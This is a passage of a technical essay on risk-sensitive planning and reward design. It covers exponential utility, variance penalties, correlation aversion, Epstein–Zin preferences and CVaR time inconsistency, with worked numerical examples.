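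The same work studies distributional dynamic programming, which plans by tracking the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. When runs have a fixed maximum length and no discounting, this method can maximise any expected utility of the return using the stock. With discounting, f must also meet the condition above. For endless runs, the proof also requires the slope of f to stay within some limit. The last two rows of the table apply these conditions to utilities from this section.

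| Aim | Limited run, γ = 1 | Limited run, γ below 1 | Endless run, γ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High expected return | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small expected distance from a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small expected squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| High probability of exceeding a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| High expected square root of the return | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
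| High expected exponential utility | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

For example, an agent on an endless run might want to maximize the probability that its return is above zero. At each step, it can collect 1 and finish, or wait and receive nothing. Collecting the 1 after a million steps still gives a positive return, so waiting one more step never seems to lower the probability of success. A planner that treats each delay as harmless can therefore wait forever and collect nothing. The limit on slope excludes this aim because its utility jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the return exceeds zero.

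An agent that tracks its running total may also be able to pursue an aim that its designer can't write as a reward. Suppose a policy scores 1 if its total is certain not to fall below zero, and 0 otherwise. A 1% risk of a negative total then scores the same as a 99% risk, so the score isn't the expectation of any utility, and no reward can reproduce it even if the state includes the running total. Distributional dynamic programming can still find the best policy if the run has a limited length and rewards aren't discounted.

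### The utility that can forget the past

One family of risk-averse utilities doesn't need a running total when there is no discounting. Exponential utility can be written as

f(G) = 1 − e^(−λG)

where a larger λ means more risk aversion. If the agent has already collected c and will collect x more, then

e^(−λ(c + x)) = e^(−λc) × e^(−λx)

The reward already collected multiplies the future term by the same positive number whatever the agent does next, so it can't change which option is better. With λ = 0.1 and nothing collected, the sure 5 scores 0.393 and the gamble scores 0.334. With 20 collected, they score 0.918 and 0.910. In both cases, the agent values the gamble as much as a sure 4.06, which economists call the gamble's certainty equivalent.

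Exponential utility can be expressed as a Markov reward if the discount can vary from step to step, as it can in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. A step that pays r gets a reward of 1 − e^(−λr), and everything after it is discounted by e^(−λr). With λ = 0.1, two payments of 5 total 0.393 + 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.632, the same as the utility of a single payment of 10. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a fixed discount factor.

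Marthe and colleagues ask which scores an agent can maximise in every environment by planning backwards from the last step, over a finite number of steps, without discounting and without tracking the reward collected so far. Any such score must satisfy the independence axiom, and adding the same amount to two returns must never reverse their order. The square root fails the second requirement. They prove that, among scores that change only slightly when the distribution of returns does, only the expected return and the exponential utilities meet both. Keeping track of the full distribution does not let the agent maximise any others.

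An agent that ignores what it has already collected never changes its attitude to risk. With λ = 0.1, it prefers the sure 5 whether it has collected nothing or a million. It also refuses any 50–50 gamble that could lose 7, however large the prize. Losing multiplies e^(−λG) by e^0.7, which is just over 2, so the average rises even if winning reduces e^(−λG) to zero. Refusing might be sensible for someone who can't afford to lose 7, but it is hard to defend for a millionaire.

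### How discounting changes exponential utility

Discounting makes the agent's risk aversion depend on time again. It multiplies the payoffs of a gamble t steps after the start by γᵗ, so the agent treats the gamble as though its risk aversion were λγᵗ instead of λ. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that faces the familiar choice ten steps after the start takes the sure 5. If the choice comes one step later, its effective risk aversion is about 0.031 and it gambles.

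Marthe and colleagues note that an agent can still plan backwards if it changes the utility at each step, a method from Chung and Sobel (1987). The best policy then depends on the time as well as the state. This is less demanding than recording the total, since the agent needs only a clock. But an agent that resets the clock at every step always takes the sure 5, even when it originally planned to gamble.

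Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, avoid the clock with a rule that Evan Porteus studied in 1975. The agent applies the same risk aversion at every step. It works out the certainty equivalent of what may follow, multiplies this by γ and adds the current reward. With Q(s, a) as the value of an action, s′ as the next state and a′ as the next action, the rule is

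Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/θ) ln E[e^(−θ max Q(s′, a′))]

where θ sets the risk aversion and the maximum is over the next action. They prove that this equation has exactly one solution, and they develop two algorithms that learn it from experience.

In their illustration, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state that gives −10 forever. At γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises expected return takes the risky action, which is worth about 0.92. With θ = 0.1, the risky action is worth about −47.6, so the agent chooses the safe one. Exponential utility can make a decision depend almost entirely on a small chance of a large loss. Here, the danger lowers the expected return from one risky step by only 0.9, but the rule treats it as a sure loss of about 48.6.

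Thoppe and colleagues equate the result with the expected exponential utility of the discounted return, but the two can differ when later returns are still uncertain. If the gamble worth a sure 4.06 today moves one step into the future, Porteus's rule values it at 0.9 × 4.06, or about 3.65. Applying exponential utility to the discounted payoffs of 9.9 and 0 gives a value of about 3.77. Porteus's rule therefore treats delay and risk differently from the exponential utility of the discounted return, and isn't just an easier way to calculate it.

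### Penalising the variance

The most familiar way to allow for risk is to subtract a penalty for variance. If k is the size of the penalty, a policy scores

E[G] − k Var(G)

In Bowling and colleagues' earlier example, always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, while choosing the opposite of the random first reward always gives 1. With k = 3, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. The second policy requires remembering the first reward, which may suggest that adding the total to the state would solve the problem here too.

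It would not, because the variance contains the square of a mean:

Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])²

The score is therefore

E[G − kG²] + k(E[G])²

The first term is an expected utility, so an agent with a record of its total could maximise it. The second term depends on the average over all possible runs, so assigning a reward to each history separately can't reproduce it, however much the agent remembers.

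A test of the independence axiom confirms this. With k = 3, a sure total of 1 scores 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75, so the sure total ranks higher. The test then adds a fair coin toss, where heads leads to one of these two options and tails leads to a sure 2.

| If the coin lands heads | Chance of a total of 1 | Chance of a total of 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
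| An even chance of 1 or 2 | 25% | 75% | 1.19 |

Adding the same result for tails to both options has reversed their order. The variance penalty therefore breaks independence as well as requiring memory.

The example also casts doubt on the penalty as a measure of prudence. An even chance of 1 or 2 is never worse than a sure 1 and is better half the time. The agent that chooses the opposite of its first reward gives up a reward after a good start, only to make its total match the total after a bad start. An agent maximizing any utility that rises with the total would not do this. Exponential utility and the variance penalty agree when returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², because the certainty equivalent is then μ − λσ²/2. Setting λ = 6 therefore matches a penalty of 3. But with that λ, the even chance of 1 or 2 has a certainty equivalent of about 1.12 under exponential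 utility, which is more than the sure 1.

Someone who wants to discourage spread can instead penalise the squared distance from a fixed target m:

E[G − k(G − m)²]

This is an expected utility, so adding the total to the state is enough. The agent's choice depends heavily on the target m. With k = 3 and m = 1, the agent again throws away the second reward after a good start, since a total of 1 scores 1 and a total of 2 scores −1. With m = 1.5, a total of 1 scores 0.25 and a total of 2 scores 1.25, so the agent always takes the reward. The first target gives the same choice as the variance penalty because 1 is the mean total of the policy that the penalty ranks highest. A designer would normally learn that mean only after solving the problem.

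## Separate attitudes to delay, variation and risk

Risk aversion about the total is easy to justify when the rewards are amounts of money. But even if each period's reward measures how good that period is for the person, the expected sum ignores whether good periods tend to occur together.

### Two good years or two bad ones

A fair coin decides how a person's next two years go. In the matched plan, heads brings two good years and tails brings two bad ones. In the split plan, heads brings a good year and then a bad one, and tails brings a bad year and then a good one. If a good year has a reward of g and a bad year b, the expected totals without discounting are

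Matched: ½(g + g) + ½(b + b) = g + b

Split: ½(g + b) + ½(b + g) = g + b

Every additive reward therefore ranks the two plans equally. Discounting makes no difference, because each year has a 50% chance of being good under either plan.

A cautious person may still prefer the split plan, which guarantees one good year. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, described this preference as a new type of risk aversion, possible only when utility depends on more than one thing (here, the quality of each year). He showed that it never arises when utility is additive. Economists now call it correlation aversion.

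A concave function of the total produces the preference for the split plan, because that plan makes the total certain. With rewards of 4 and 2, the expected square root of the total is 2.45 for the split plan and 2.41 for the matched one. A preference about whether life gets better or worse over time can't explain the choice, since the split plan is equally likely to do either. Someone who dislikes ups and downs has a reason to choose the matched plan instead, because both of its possible lives are steady.

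### Whether preferring the split plan is a mistake

A critic can argue that each year has the same chance of being good under both plans, so if only the quality of the years matters, the split plan has no advantage. Many apparent reasons for preferring it are also errors in the rewards. For example, a person may be able to save during a good year, or may fall ill after two bad years in a row. The second year's reward then depends on the first year, and an expected sum with the correct rewards may favour the split plan without any correlation aversion.

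A defender compares whole lives. The matched plan has a 50% chance of producing a life with no good years, while the split plan has no chance of doing so. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) compares correlation aversion with ordinary risk aversion, the preference for avoiding extremes within a period. A correlation-averse person also wants to avoid extremes across periods.

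The critic's argument depends on both Bernoulli's hypothesis and the claim that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Someone can accept that claim and still refuse to gamble with the total. Refusing seems reasonable when two bad years would be a disaster. It is harder to defend when the stakes are small and the gambles are frequent, because many separate coin tosses will produce a mixture of good and bad years anyway.

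Experiments show that people often have this preference. Andersen and colleagues gave a representative sample of Danish adults 40 choices between two lotteries, each of which made two payments from two weeks to twelve months apart. One lottery always paid a large sum and a small sum, in random order. The other paid either two large sums or two small ones. The chance of two large sums rose from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, which let the researchers see how good the odds had to be before someone switched to the second lottery. After allowing for attitudes to delay and to single-date risks, the researchers found that people were correlation-averse. *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (2023) and a separate experiment by Lanier, Miao and colleagues found the same.

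These results are evidence against the additive model as a description of behaviour, but they don't show whether the preference is wise. Participants chose between sums of money, which they could save and spend later, so they may have been cautious about their total income rather than their well-being.

### One curve for two attitudes

Economists usually calculate each period's reward from consumption. If c is the amount consumed and u is a utility function, the discounted additive model scores a plan by

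E[u(c₀) + γu(c₁) + γ²u(c₂) + …]

The curvature of u determines both how much the person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption. Suppose u is the square root. An even chance of consuming 16 or 4 in one year has an expected utility of 3, the same as a sure 9. Without discounting, consuming 16 one year and 4 the next has a total utility of 6, the same as consuming 9 in both years. The equivalent amount is 9 in both cases, although only the first involves risk. A more sharply curved function, −1/c, lowers both amounts to 6.4.

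No choice of u gives both 6.4 for the gamble and 9 for the uneven years. Yet a seasonal worker used to lean months might not mind getting 16 one year and 4 the next, but still refuse to bet a year's income on a coin toss.

The standard measure of dislike of risk is relative risk aversion (RRA), which concerns gambles over a proportion of what one has. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) measures how readily a person moves consumption from one period to another, so a low EIS means a strong preference for evenness. When u is a power of consumption, the additive model requires

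RRA = 1/EIS

People often seem reluctant to shift consumption between periods. According to Andersen and colleagues, the model can fit that reluctance only with "absurdly high" risk aversion. *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* finds no theoretical or empirical support for linking the two attitudes.

### A recursion with three settings

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, developed preferences that can separate these attitudes. The person values a plan backwards from its last period and adjusts for risk at each step. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, writes one version as

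V_t = u(c_t) + βφ⁻¹(E[φ(V_{t+1})])

Here V_t is the value of the plan from period t onwards. The discount factor β sets the attitude to delay, the curvature of u sets the attitude to uneven consumption, and the function φ sets the attitude to risk in the value of the future. The part after β is the certainty equivalent of the uncertain future value. If φ is a straight line, the certainty equivalent is the mean and the formula becomes the discounted additive model. Porteus's rule from the previous section is another special case, with u(c) = c and φ(x) = −e^(−θx).

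Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, developed a family of preferences that economists now use widely. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, write its best-known version as

U_t^ρ = (1 − β)c_t^ρ + β(E[U_{t+1}^α])^(ρ/α)

U_t is in units of consumption. It is the steady amount that would be as good as the plan. The three parameters work as follows:

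| Parameter | Attitude | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| β | Delay | Weight on the future, with 1 − β on the present |
| ρ | Uneven consumption | EIS = 1/(1 − ρ), so a lower ρ means more dislike of unevenness |
| α | Risk | RRA = 1 − α, so a lower α means more dislike of risk |

Setting α equal to ρ gives the additive model again.

The seasonal worker has ρ = ½ and α = −1. With β = ½, two years count equally. Consuming 16 and then 4 is worth the same as consuming 9 in both years, because √U = ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3. An even chance of 16 or 4 is worth a certain 6.4, because 1/U = ½ × 1/16 + ½ × 1/4. The table uses the same parameters to value four two-year plans just before the first coin toss. In each year, every plan gives a 50% chance of 16 and a 50% chance of 4.

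| Plan | Expected sum of square roots | Epstein–Zin value |
|---|---|---|
| Matched: one coin decides both years | 6 | 6.40 |
| One coin toss at the start of each year | 6 | 6.93 |
| Two coin tosses at the start, one for each year | 6 | 7.48 |
| Split: one coin decides which year gets 16 | 6 | 9.00 |

The calculation for the second row starts with the second year, whose coin toss is worth a sure 6.4. The square root of 6.4 is 2.53. If the first coin lands heads, √U = ½ × 4 + ½ × 2.53, so the two years together are worth 10.66. If it lands tails, they are worth 5.13. Averaging the reciprocals of 10.66 and 5.13, then inverting the result, gives 6.93.

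The worker prefers the split plan to the matched one, as a cautious person might. Stanca studies the choice between a single coin for all periods and a new coin for each. With a single coin, a person learns the whole future at once, which appeals to someone who likes early news, but good luck in one period cannot make up for bad luck in another. Under Epstein–Zin preferences that favour early news, losing that chance to offset bad luck always matters more than getting the news early. This worker would give up about 7.6% of consumption in both years to replace the single coin with one for each year. Stanca calls the amount a person would give up to stop luck persisting across periods the persistence premium.

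### Paying for early news

The plans in the second and third rows give every combination of consumption levels the same probability. They differ only in when the second toss happens, and the worker can't use an early result to change what they consume. The worker would still give up about 7.4% of consumption in both years to have the second toss early.

A late toss makes the adjustment for risk apply twice, once to the second year alone and again to both years together, while an early toss makes it apply only once. This also explains the two values for the delayed gamble in the previous section. Porteus's rule gives 3.77 if the person learns the result immediately and receives the payoff one step later, and 3.65 if they learn it only when the payoff arrives.

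Epstein and colleagues state the general condition. A person with these preferences pays for early news exactly when

RRA > 1/EIS

The worker meets the condition, since RRA is 2 and 1/EIS is ½. Researchers who use these preferences to explain asset prices usually choose parameters that meet it too. Epstein and colleagues therefore asked what share of consumption, now and in every later period, such a person would give up to learn everything next period. They call this share the timing premium.

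| How consumption varies | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is independent from month to month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Expected growth drifts slowly | 10 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Expected growth and volatility drift slowly | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters strike with a constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters strike with a slowly changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

The timing premium is largest when good and bad times persist. For comparison, the person in the third row would give up 57% of consumption to remove all risk. Bringing RRA close to 1/EIS almost eliminates the timing premium, but it also links attitudes to risk and variation again.

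Epstein and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would give up a quarter or more of lifetime consumption for news they can't use, though they admit this is a subjective judgement. They consider two reasons for paying. Early news may help with plans the model leaves out, as Kreps and Porteus suggested, but justifying so large a premium would take a more specific explanation. Early news may also relieve anxiety, but anxiety should matter more when the wait is longer, so a person's willingness to bear a given risk would change as the date approached. For someone who follows the recursion, that willingness doesn't change this way, so anxiety can't explain their premium.

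Some people decline to learn the results of medical tests even when the results would be useful, which suggests that they would pay to avoid early news. Meissner and Pfeiffer tested preferences about the timing of news more directly in a 2022 experiment, reported by Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*. About 40% of participants didn't care when they learned the outcome. The experimenters also used each person's measured attitudes to time and risk to predict a timing premium, but the predictions were negatively correlated with the observed premiums.

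Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, identify another drawback. Suppose a person must choose between two coin flips. The first gives either a large prize soon or a small prize later, and the second gives either a small prize soon or a large prize later. Impatience would seem to favor the first flip, but it contains both the best and the worst result, so a strong enough dislike of risk reverses the choice. Dillenberger and colleagues show that the impatient choice requires risk aversion to be close to 1/EIS, which is not the case for the usual Epstein–Zin parameters. Lanier and colleagues found evidence that people do make the impatient choice.

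### An alternative that ignores the date of news

Kubler and colleagues explain that standard models can't always separate the two attitudes fully while also making the person indifferent to when news arrives and still willing to follow the plan later. They examine a 1978 model by Selden and Stux that keeps the separation and the indifference. In this model, the person replaces each future period's uncertain consumption with its certainty equivalent, as seen from today, then adds up the discounted utilities of these sure amounts.

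With the worker's attitudes, every year in all four plans has a certainty equivalent of 6.4, so each plan is worth 6.4. The worker would no longer give up any reward for early news, but would also no longer prefer the split plan. The worker may also want to change plans after seeing how the first coin lands.

Kubler and colleagues found that an investor with a common form of these preferences keeps to the plan if and only if the best available portfolio has the same certainty-equivalent return whatever has happened so far. When they relaxed this condition in simulations with a relative risk aversion (RRA) of 10 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 1.5, the inconsistency reduced the investor's welfare by about 4%. They caution against comparing this loss directly with the timing premiums, which come from different models of consumption.

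### Six targets and six best plans

Attitudes to delay and risk can interact even when each plan has only one reward. Moghimi and colleagues place an agent in the corner of an eight-by-eight grid, where it can move only up or right. Six targets lie along the diagonal, and the run ends when the agent reaches one. The agent's only real decision is which target to aim for.

| Target | Step at which it pays | Equally likely payoffs | Weight with γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic weight, k = 1 |
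|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 or 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 or 0 | 0.512 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 or 10 | 0.328 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 for certain | 0.210 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 9 | 70 or 20 | 0.134 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 11 | 40 or 30 | 0.086 | 0.083 |

Moghimi and colleagues multiply each payoff by its weight and then take either the mean or the certainty equivalent under exponential utility. Combining three levels of risk aversion with two discount curves gives six different best targets, shown here with their values.

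| Risk aversion | Best target with γ = 0.8 | Best target with hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | Target 2 (17.92) | Target 1 (10.00) |
| λ = 0.5 | Target 3 (4.65) | Target 5 (3.23) |
| λ = 1.5 | Target 4 (4.19) | Target 6 (2.79) |

Risk aversion rules out targets 1 and 2, which have a 50% chance of giving no reward. With λ = 0.5, such a gamble is never worth more than 1.39, however large the possible reward. As risk aversion rises within each column, the agent chooses safer targets.

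Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose farther ones. Under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8, each target has 64% of the weight of the one before it. Under hyperbolic discounting, target 2 has 50% of the weight of target 1, and the percentages for the later targets are 67%, 75%, 80% and 83%. The hyperbolic agent is therefore less patient than the exponential one between the first two targets and more patient after that.

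The risk-neutral agent chooses between targets 1 and 2. Target 2 takes more steps to reach, but its mean payoff is 1.75 times that of target 1. The agent therefore prefers target 2 only if its weight is more than 57% of target 1's. It chooses target 2 when the figure is 64% and target 1 when it is 50%.

The risk-averse agents choose among later targets, where hyperbolic discounting is more patient than discounting with γ = 0.8. Under hyperbolic discounting, target 5 is worth 7 or 2 and target 3 about 6.7 or 1.7, so target 5 is better on both the higher and the lower result. With γ = 0.8, target 3 is better on both, at about 13.1 or 3.3 against 9.4 or 2.7 for target 5. The preference also reverses between targets 4 and 6. Target 4 gives a sure 20, which is worth 2.5 under hyperbolic discounting, while target 6 is worth 3.3 or 2.5. With γ = 0.8, target 4 is worth 4.2 and target 6 only 3.4 or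 2.6.

### What kind of number ranks the plans

An ordinary reward can still rank every policy in the grid. For a risk-averse agent, the designer can multiply each payoff x by its discount d, give a reward of 1 − e^(−λdx) when the agent reaches the target, and apply no further discounting. The expected reward is then the expected utility of the discounted payoff. This works because the agent always reaches a given target at the same step. If it could wait along the way, the state would also have to include the current time step.

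No such reward can reproduce the worker's Epstein–Zin preferences. Every history of consumption has the same probability under the plans with early and late coin tosses, so averaging the values of those histories would make the plans tie, but the worker values the early-toss plan at 7.48 and the late-toss plan at 6.93. Kreps and Porteus say that such choices "cannot be represented by a single cardinal utility function" of the payoffs. Adding the date of each piece of news to the history isn't enough in general, because the value of a plan before a late toss depends on the coin's odds as well as on how it lands.

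Each of the worker's plans still has one number, and a higher number always means a better plan. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) uses the same approach to rank strategies in decision problems with a finite number of steps. The agent can calculate the number backwards without keeping a running total. Raising the value of any later part never lowers the value of the whole, so a plan that is best at the start is still best later. Of the three claims about reward in the first section, only the weakest holds for these preferences, namely that a number ranks the plans. That number is not an average of the values of separate histories, so it can't be an expected sum of rewards.

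## Tail risk and plans that are later abandoned

Exponential utility and Epstein–Zin preferences take every possible outcome into account, but banks and safety engineers often want to know only how bad the bad cases are. They usually measure this with conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the mean return over a stated worst fraction of cases. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) report in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that banking regulators have adopted measures of this kind, and that researchers have applied risk-averse learning to self-driving cars and the timing of liver transplants.

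An agent that plans by CVaR can change its mind without learning anything relevant. It may choose a plan because the plan's worst cases are less bad than those of the alternatives, then reject the plan as soon as the time comes to carry it out.

### Two measures of risk

Let α be the fraction of cases that count as bad. If a plan has four equally likely returns of 0, 4, 8 and 20, its CVaR at α = ½ is the mean of 0 and 4, which is 2. At α = 1 it is the overall mean of 8, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst return. Hau and colleagues give a formula that also works when the boundary of the worst fraction falls in the middle of an outcome:

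CVaR(G) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − G, 0)] }

The formula multiplies the average shortfall below a threshold z by 1/α and subtracts the result from z. The best z is the return that separates the worst fraction of returns from the rest, which economists call the value at risk. In the example, z = 4 gives 4 − 2 × 1 = 2.

Value at risk ignores how bad the worst cases are. If a plan that returned a sure 4 acquires a 1% chance of −10,000, its value at risk at the worst-half level is still 4, but its CVaR falls to about −196. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that a large class of measures, including CVaR, is sensitive to rare, extreme losses in this way. Some researchers consider this an advantage because the measure reflects large losses. It also means that a CVaR estimated from data can depend on a handful of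 extreme observations.

The entropic risk measure uses all the outcomes but gives bad ones more weight:

Ent(G) = −(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λG)]

The entropic measure is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility. For the four returns above, it is about 5.7 at λ = 0.1, 1.4 at λ = 1 and 0.1 at λ = 10. It approaches the mean as λ shrinks and the worst case as λ grows, so it covers the same range as CVaR. But unlike CVaR, it satisfies the independence axiom, because it ranks plans in the same order as an expected utility.

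### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break that axiom. One common version is a lottery with 100 tickets and these prizes, in millions of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a million, and D to C, because the chances of winning are about the same and D's prize is larger. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by independence they can't affect either choice. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so someone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes can therefore fit a preference for both A over B and D over C.

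The philosopher Lara Buchak defends these answers in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as p². If the prizes of 0, 1 and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the options score as follows:

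| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.1² × 2 | 0.02 |

A beats B and D beats C. CVaR is a special case of Buchak's rule, in which r(p) is 0 until p reaches 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. But it is too crude to reproduce Allais's pattern. At the worst-half level, C and D both score 0 because each leaves the person with nothing in most cases.

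The independence axiom requires evaluating a gamble one ticket at a time. Buchak argues that people may also care about features of the whole gamble, such as its minimum, and that a person's aims and beliefs don't determine how much weight the worst possibilities should get. A defender of independence can reply that drawing ticket 1 is worse under B than under D, because the person who chose B gave up a sure million and will regret it. If so, the table describes the outcomes incorrectly by omitting regret, and the choices don't violate the axiom. Regret probably explains some people's choices, but others would choose A for its guarantee even if they expected to feel no regret.

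The standard objection to Buchak concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose the organisers first announce whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven, and the person then chooses between A and B. If it is, the choice is between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of five million. Under Buchak's rule, these score 1 and (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so a person who planned to take the sure million switches to B in the only case where the choice makes a difference. Critics conclude that the 89 other tickets never gave the person a good reason to choose A, since those tickets can no longer win. Buchak's defender can answer that the person was evaluating the whole lottery, in which those tickets could still win, and that a plan can be reasonable as a whole even if one part looks unattractive on its own.

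### A gamble that looks good only in advance

CVaR produces the same kind of reversal with simpler numbers. An agent ranks each plan by its mean payoff in the worst half of cases. It tosses a fair coin and receives 100 on heads. On tails, it chooses between a sure 4 and a second toss that pays 10 or 2.

| Plan after tails | Possible returns | CVaR before the first toss | CVaR after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
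| Take the sure 4 | 100 or 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss again | 100, 10 or 2 | 6 | 2 |

Before the first toss, the worst half of the outcomes is everything that could happen after tails. The agent averages over all of those outcomes, so it is neutral about risk within that branch and prefers the gamble, which has a mean of 6, to the sure 4. After tails comes up, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is just the 2, so the agent prefers the sure 4, even though it has learned nothing about the second coin.

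The agent prefers 4 to the gamble, but mixing each with an even chance of 100 reverses the preference, which violates independence.

An agent that drifts, in Strotz's sense, plans to gamble and then takes the 4. If it foresees this, it values its prospects before the first toss at only 4, but it would value them at 6 if it had to decide in advance. It would therefore give up almost 2 units of return in every outcome to be bound to a choice before seeing the coin. An expected-utility maximiser would never give up return to avoid free information that only it can use.

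### Binding the agent to its first plan

One solution is for the agent to commit to the plan that looked best at the start. Researchers call a measure static if the agent applies it once, to the total return, and the gamble ranks highest under a static CVaR. But after tails, the agent must take an option it now scores at 2 when another available option scores 4.

In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed how to compute such plans by adding the running total to the state. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a simpler construction for problems with a fixed number of steps. It uses the threshold formula for CVaR. For a fixed z, the quantity inside the maximum is the expectation of a concave utility:

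f(G) = z − (1/α) max(z − G, 0)

With the threshold z = 10 and α = ½, any return of 10 or more scores 10, a return of 4 scores −2, and a return of 2 scores −6. After tails, the sure option scores −2 and the gamble averages 2, so the agent still gambles. Averaging each of these with the 10 for heads gives 4 for the sure option and 6 for the gamble, which are their CVaRs before the first toss. The agent keeps to its plan because it keeps the original z. If it recalculated z after tails, it would switch to the sure 4.

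In longer problems, the reward for each step is the change in f as the running total grows, as it was for the square root. A planner solves the problem for each threshold z and keeps the best pair of threshold and policy. Chávez and Li prove that the best policy needs no randomness and no record of the past except the running total.

This method finds the best policy but doesn't give a reward that ranks every policy as CVaR does. With the threshold z = 10, a sure 20 and a sure 30 both score 10, although the second has the higher CVaR. A different threshold would fix that comparison, but no single reward can order every pair correctly, because ranking by expected reward always satisfies independence and CVaR doesn't.

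### Recording a risk level instead

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues published another method, which records a changing risk level instead of the total. In the coin example, the worst half contains every tails case and no heads cases. The agent can therefore set its level to 100% after tails, which makes it maximise the mean, and to 0% after heads. It then gambles as planned.

Hau and colleagues confirm that this method correctly scores a fixed policy, but they prove that it can fail to find the best one, however finely the planner divides the risk levels. Their result contradicts optimality claims in several published papers and affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

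In a variation on the coin example, heads pays 6, and tails leads to a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 20 or 0. The sure plan has a CVaR of 4. The gamble has a CVaR of 3, because the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between 0 and 6.

In this method, an imaginary opponent chooses how much of the worst half comes from tails, aiming to make the agent's score as low as possible. The table gives the score for three of the opponent's options.

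| Share of the worst half taken from tails | Sure 4 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 62.5% | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 100% | 4 | 10 |

For a fixed plan, the opponent picks the lowest number in that plan's column, which gives the correct scores of 4 and 3. But when the method searches for the best plan, it lets the agent respond to the opponent. The agent takes the plan with the higher number in each row, and the opponent then picks the row where that number is lowest. The result is 4.75, which no policy can achieve. The two plans tie in that row, so the method may recommend the gamble.

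In reality, the agent has to choose a plan before knowing which cases will be that plan's worst. Hau and colleagues find the same fault in a decomposition for a related measure, the entropic value at risk. Value at risk has a decomposition that works, and methods that record the running total are unaffected.

### Measuring risk one step at a time

Instead of binding itself, an agent can apply the risk measure separately at each step, working backwards from the end. This is a nested measure. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, write it for costs, and for rewards it has the same form:

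r₀ + ρ₀(r₁ + ρ₁(r₂ + ρ₂(r₃ + …)))

Each ρ measures the risk of what follows, given what the agent knows at that step. In the original coin example, the agent first compares its options after tails, where the sure 4 beats the gamble's 2. It then takes the worse half of the outcomes 100 and 4, which is 4. So it plans to take the sure option after tails, and it still wants to when the time comes.

Suppose two plans give the same reward now, and the first will score at least as high as the second at the next step whatever happens. A time-consistent risk measure must then score the first plan at least as high now. Ruszczyński and Zhang explain that, under basic conditions, every time-consistent measure has the nested form. If each step's risk depends only on the current state, at least one best policy needs no record of the past.

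However, the nested score no longer describes the worst half of total returns. The gamble's nested score is 2, the mean of its worst quarter, and the caution compounds with every step. Suppose the agent will toss ten fair coins and receive 1 for each head. The mean of the worst half of totals is about 3.8. A nested CVaR at the same level counts each coin as 0, so it values the whole series at 0, as though the agent were certain to win nothing, when the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

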